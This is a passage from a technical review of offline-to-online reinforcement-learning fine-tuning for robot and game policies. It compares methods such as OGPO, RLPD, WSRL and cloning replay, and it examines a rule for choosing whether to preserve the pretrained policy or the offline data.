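Other results suggest that some of the improvement comes from new actions. In EXPO, selecting actions without editing them performed much worse than doing both. In DICE-RL, dropping the penalty on useful corrections helped most on Tool Hang and the transport task, so staying close to the original proposals had been limiting the policy. After fine-tuning with Q2RL, the robot typically used the cloned policy to grasp and align the pipe and the new policy to insert it. It also used the new policy to grasp parts in places the demonstrations had not covered.

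*OGPO* makes the strongest case for changing the whole policy. Like DPPO, it treats each refinement step as an action, but it ends the sequence at the finished robot action and uses a critic's estimate of that action's value as the reward. It can therefore generate and compare many robot actions for one recorded state without moving the robot. On two Robomimic tasks, DPPO took about ten times as long as OGPO to reach the same success rates.

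The paper compared OGPO with the outside corrections, starting from cloned policies that succeeded at most half the time and using no offline data. DSRL did poorly on kitchen tasks where the cloned policy was weak. EXPO was strong on the robot-hand tasks but weak or unstable on the kitchen tasks and most Robomimic tasks. Best-of-N selection followed by cloning levelled off below OGPO on most tasks, which the paper attributes to the fact that cloning cannot widen the range of actions. Combining steering with corrections beat either one alone on the square-nut task but was worse than OGPO.

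These comparisons depend on the setup. EXPO performs well when it can keep the offline data, and the DSRL runs used a flow-matching policy, which may have made them less stable. DICE-RL reached over 90% on Tool Hang with a frozen policy that started at 45%, so freezing the policy does not always prevent success on a hard task. Neither paper's main comparison includes the other's method.

Changing the whole policy also makes it easier for the policy to exploit the critic's mistakes. The basic version of OGPO, trained with a one-point penalty for every step before completion, sometimes learned to rush and succeeded less often. When its critic used camera images, it didn't improve until the researchers added further safeguards. DSRL and EXPO also failed to learn from images without offline data, so methods that leave the imitation policy fixed can still fail when the critic can't rank its actions.

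## Should fine-tuning hold on to the old data or the old policy?

An update that improves one of a policy's behaviours can damage another, because the same weights produce both. Fine-tuning can protect earlier learning by continuing to train on the offline data or by keeping the policy close to its pretrained version, but both methods also make it harder for the policy to change. Li and colleagues named their two measures of a fine-tuning run after this trade-off between *stability* and *plasticity*.

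### Keeping the old data

The simplest way to keep the old data is to fix its share of every batch. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) present RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which draws half of each batch from the offline dataset and half from new experience.

With uniform sampling from a single buffer, the share of old data in each batch would depend on the size of the dataset. With a million offline steps and 10,000 online ones, only about 1% of each batch would be new. With 4,000 demonstration steps and 200,000 online ones, only 2% would be demonstrations. In the researchers' tests, loading a large, mediocre dataset into one buffer helped at first but limited later improvement. The exact share mattered little as long as each batch contained both kinds of data.

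RLPD keeps the data but has no pretrained policy to preserve, because its policy and its ten critics start with random weights. *Layer normalisation* keeps the critics stable by rescaling the values that enter each critic's last layer. This limits the output to

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the size of the last layer's weights. A critic can still overrate an untried action, but its estimate can't grow without limit, and the policy remains free to try the action. With only 22 human demonstrations for the robot-hand tasks, RLPD still beat the best earlier method. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of them.

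Across 21 tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, all of which used pretraining. It effectively solved all six AntMaze tasks within 300,000 steps. Either the pretrained policies in the earlier work were of little use, or the fine-tuning methods failed to make good use of them.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, let the share of old data vary. They pretrained a HalfCheetah agent on medium data and then fine-tuned it on online data alone, which cut its return from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Sampling uniformly from all the data prevented the fall but made later improvement slow. Their *balanced replay* trains a network to estimate a ratio for every recorded step:

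w(s, a) = frequency in the online data / frequency in the offline data

The program then samples steps in proportion to w, so a step with a ratio of 2 enters batches ten times as often as one with a ratio of 0.2. Old recordings that resemble the current policy's behaviour stay in use, and the others are sampled less and less. On Walker, offline data from a random policy soon dropped out of the batches, while medium-expert data remained useful throughout fine-tuning.

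Balanced replay alone was not enough because the critic could still overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, so Lee and colleagues pretrained five agents with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and averaged their critics. They dropped the conservative penalty during fine-tuning, so the critics became less pessimistic as new data arrived. In a separate test, they paired the same starting policy with either a pessimistic or an ordinary critic. The return under the ordinary critic fell to zero at one point with medium-expert data, but the two critics did about equally well with data from a random policy, which cover many more actions.

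### Dropping the data after a warm-up

Training on a large dataset throughout fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, and the old data can limit how much the policy improves. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied how fine-tuning fails without the old data. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) dropped to almost zero success and never recovered. Cal-QL, which limits CQL's pessimism, recovered but barely improved on its starting level.

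They trace the fall to a downward spiral in the critic. Suppose a charger robot is in a state worth 0.6 and reaches a slightly unfamiliar next state, where the pessimistic critic values the policy's action at 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and no reward yet, the training target is 0.09. An update halfway to the target lowers the first state's estimated value from 0.6 to about 0.35, and the target for the step before it falls from 0.54 to 0.31. By the time the critic recovers, the policy may have lost its good behaviour.

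*Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning* (WSRL) discards the offline data and starts by running the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps. These rollouts fill the new replay buffer with states and actions whose values the critic already estimates fairly well. Training then continues with soft actor-critic, using ten critics and no pessimism.

The main comparison covers seven maze, kitchen and robot-hand tasks. Among methods without access to the offline data, WSRL was clearly the best overall. Only JSRL matched it on the robot-hand tasks, and JSRL did much worse on the others. In JSRL, the pretrained policy starts each episode and the learning policy finishes it. WSRL also learned at least as fast as Cal-QL and RLPD when those methods kept the full offline dataset.

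Fresh rollouts worked better for the warm-up than the same number of steps of offline data, and filling the buffer with random actions brought almost no benefit. A warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes too short, while 20,000 steps slowed improvement on one kitchen task. Even with the warm-up, performance usually dipped and then recovered quickly. Keeping the policy fixed for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic trained did not prevent the dip.

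On a real robot arm, WSRL raised the number of successful peg insertions from 13 to 20 out of 20 trials in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A method based on RLPD had the same 17,000 steps of offline data but no pretrained policy, and it failed all 20 trials after 50 minutes.

All of these policies came from offline reinforcement learning, which also trained a critic. Behavior cloning does not train one, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning after imitation.

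### Skills the policy stops practising

A policy can also lose skills that it will need later in the same task. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) divides a task's states into "close" ones, which the policy reaches from the start, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. Early in fine-tuning, the policy trains almost entirely on close states. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, this training can worsen the policy's behaviour in far states before it reaches them.

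They describe two cases:

- **State coverage gap:** the pretrained policy is good in the far states but has never learned the close ones. For example, a robot can pick up a cylinder but can't open the drawer that contains it. While it learns to open the drawer, it forgets how to pick up the cylinder.
- **Imperfect cloning gap:** the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that handles the whole task. Small errors keep it from reaching the far states. If it had an even chance of passing each of four levels, it would see the fifth in only 6% of episodes.

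They tested four ways to keep the old skills:

| Remedy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to the weights that most affect the pretrained policy's outputs |
| Cloning replay | Keeps action probabilities close to the pretrained policy's in stored states from pretraining |
| Kickstarting | Does the same in the states the current policy visits |
| Episodic memory | Keeps examples from pretraining in the replay buffer |

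Cloning replay avoids the feedback loop that ruined Islam and colleagues' policies because it trains the current policy to copy a fixed policy's actions in old states, rather than the current policy's own latest actions.

The clearest case of an imperfect clone comes from NetHack, a dungeon game with a new layout in every run. The pretrained network had cloned 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program, and scored just over 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level, although AutoAscend regularly went deeper. Ordinary fine-tuning with a version of PPO lowered the score, and the policy never recovered. Kickstarting raised the score to over 10,000, twice the previous best for a neural network. Cloning replay came second, and elastic weight consolidation did poorly.

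Kickstarting still failed to preserve some skills. One was solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in NetHack that gives no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. The fine-tuned policy did not reach the puzzle early in training, so kickstarting had no states in which to preserve that skill. Cloning replay kept training the policy on the puzzle using AutoAscend's games.

To study a state coverage gap, Wołczyk and colleagues used a robot that had to hammer a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and then push another object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do only the last two stages. Ordinary fine-tuning was no better than learning from scratch, but with cloning replay the policy completed all four stages in 80% of episodes. Kickstarting failed here because it also tied the policy to the pretrained network's useless actions in the first two stages.

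After only 100,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the network's success rate on the final stage had fallen to zero, even though it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions there. However, holding on to a poor policy prevents it from improving.

### Comparing the policy with its data

Li and colleagues propose comparing the pretrained policy's average return with the average return of the episodes in the dataset, then preserving the policy or the data, whichever has the higher return. If the two returns are about equal, either choice should work.

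They tested this rule on 21 datasets, each with three kinds of pretraining: Cal-QL, the actor-critic method ReBRAC, and behaviour cloning. This gave 63 settings, with ten seeds each. Differences of less than 0.05 counted as equal, on a scale where 1 is expert performance or certain success. To preserve the policy, they used either WSRL's warm-up or the constraints of an offline algorithm. To preserve the data, they filled half of each batch with it, with or without resetting the networks to random weights. They then compared the better method from each pair after up to 500,000 steps:

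| Before fine-tuning | Settings | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Preserving the data won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than data | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Data better than policy | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings (71%). Always predicting a win for preserving the policy would have been right in 27 (43%). In 15 settings, the rule either predicted a winner when there was no clear difference or predicted no clear difference when one approach won. In the other three, it predicted the wrong winner. The rule did worst in the eight settings where policy and data were about equal, but in six of those the two approaches ended less than 0.1 apart.

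The result depends somewhat on how close two outcomes must be to count as equal. With no margin, the rule was right in 46 settings, and the opposite of what it predicted happened in five. With a margin of 0.1, those counts fell to 37 and two.

The rule helps explain why WSRL and RLPD can each look like the better method. On one large-maze dataset, where the Cal-QL policy succeeded 25% of the time and 11% of the recorded episodes were successes, WSRL did much better than RLPD. RLPD did much better on a ball-moving task, where the policy succeeded 1% of the time and every recorded episode was a success.

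A wrong choice seems to cost more in one direction. The next table gives the best score during fine-tuning minus the policy's or the data's starting level, whichever was higher. A negative number means that fine-tuning never reached that level:

| Method | Policy better: 50,000 steps | Policy better: 500,000 steps | Data better: 50,000 steps | Data better: 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.17 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −0.22 |
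| Warm-up | 0.17 | 0.47 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Half of each batch offline | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| Half offline, networks reset | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.42 | 0.10 |
| Half offline, with offline constraints | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.37 | −0.17 |

When the policy was better than the data, keeping the data instead of using a warm-up lowered performance by only 0.05 after 500,000 steps. When the data were better, dropping them lowered performance by 0.20, or by 0.28 compared with the version that reset the networks. The results vary widely between tasks, but they suggest keeping the data when it is unclear which is better.

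The cloned policies did worse than their data on 11 of the 21 datasets and better on only five, while the policies from Cal-QL and ReBRAC did worse than theirs on six each. Following the rule therefore means keeping the data more often after cloning than after offline reinforcement learning.

### What happens to the critic

To explain the failures, Li and colleagues track how well the critic still fits the offline data, plotting its squared temporal-difference error for Cal-QL policies. When fine-tuning dropped data that were better than the policy, the error passed 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps and the Q-values diverged. When the policy was better than the dropped data, the error peaked near 100 and the Q-values on the offline data did not diverge. Keeping the data prevented the problem in both cases.

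The critic's error on new data was lower with a warm-up than with offline data, even when the warm-up led to worse performance. When a policy succeeds in 1% of its episodes, almost all the values the critic has to predict are zero, so it can fit the new data well without learning what leads to success. The offline episodes include successes, and a critic that stops training on them can lose what it learned from them.

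A growing error on old data shows that the critic is forgetting, but not whether the task still needs what it forgets. The error also grew in settings where dropping the data was the right choice. A maze dataset, for example, covers many routes that a robot with a single goal no longer needs. Zhou and colleagues found that WSRL's policy moved away from its pretrained behaviour in the offline states but changed little in the states it visited online.

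### Two cases

Suppose a cloned policy plugs in a charger 85% of the time. It was trained on recordings of one operator, who always approached the socket from the same angle and succeeded 70% of the time. The rule favours preserving the policy. A team would collect rollouts with the policy fixed, then fine-tune without the recordings, because they contain little that the policy can't already do. The team would still need the recordings once to train a first critic, as Li and colleagues did for their cloned policies.

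The answer changes if the operator deleted the failed attempts. The recordings would then have a 100% success rate, and the rule would favour keeping them even if cloning them produced a policy just as good. A cloned policy can never beat a dataset that contains only successes. This is a serious weakness of the rule for imitation, because people often save only their good demonstrations. Every episode in Li and colleagues' three robot-hand datasets was a success, so all nine pretrained policies counted as worse than their data.

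The "partial" kitchen dataset is an example of good mixed data with a weak policy. Its recorded episodes average 0.59 and the cloned policy scores 0.22, so the rule favours keeping the data in every batch. Cal-QL produced a policy that scored 0.76 on the same dataset, and for that policy the rule favours holding on to the policy instead. The choice therefore depends on how the policy was pretrained as well as on the data. When the data are better than the policy, resetting the networks is also worth considering if there is time for a long run. It gave the better result in 13 of the 23 such settings, but it lowers performance at first.

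### What to measure, and what remains open

The rule requires measuring the average return of complete recorded episodes and of the pretrained policy in the real task before fine-tuning. The second measurement can take many trials. With 20 trials and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, more than twice the rule's margin. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 400 trials.

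The critic's estimates are a poor substitute for these trials. When Li and colleagues used Q-values instead of the policy's measured return, the rule was right in 32 settings and gave the opposite of the correct answer in 19. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) also consider offline estimates too unreliable for choosing a policy. They spend 1,000 of every 5,000 online steps on evaluation, which leaves fewer for training.

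They also found that a policy's return before fine-tuning can understate its potential. In three maze tasks, their pretrained policies did worse on average than random actions, yet a little fine-tuning could improve them substantially, often faster than training from scratch. Their method starts with 16 pretrained policies and repeatedly fine-tunes whichever looks most promising based on its recent progress. With a budget of a million steps, it averaged 82% of the best achievable score, compared with 64% for fine-tuning one policy chosen at random. It performed poorly when the policies showed no progress for a long time.

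The rule doesn't specify how much old data to use, when to stop using it or which episodes to keep. It also doesn't account for coverage, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. For example, a dataset with a low average return may contain the only recording of a robot backing off to free a caught plug.

A single average can also hide useful skills. The robot that could remove the bolt but not hammer the nail would have scored zero on the whole task, and resetting its network would have erased the two skills that cloning replay preserved.
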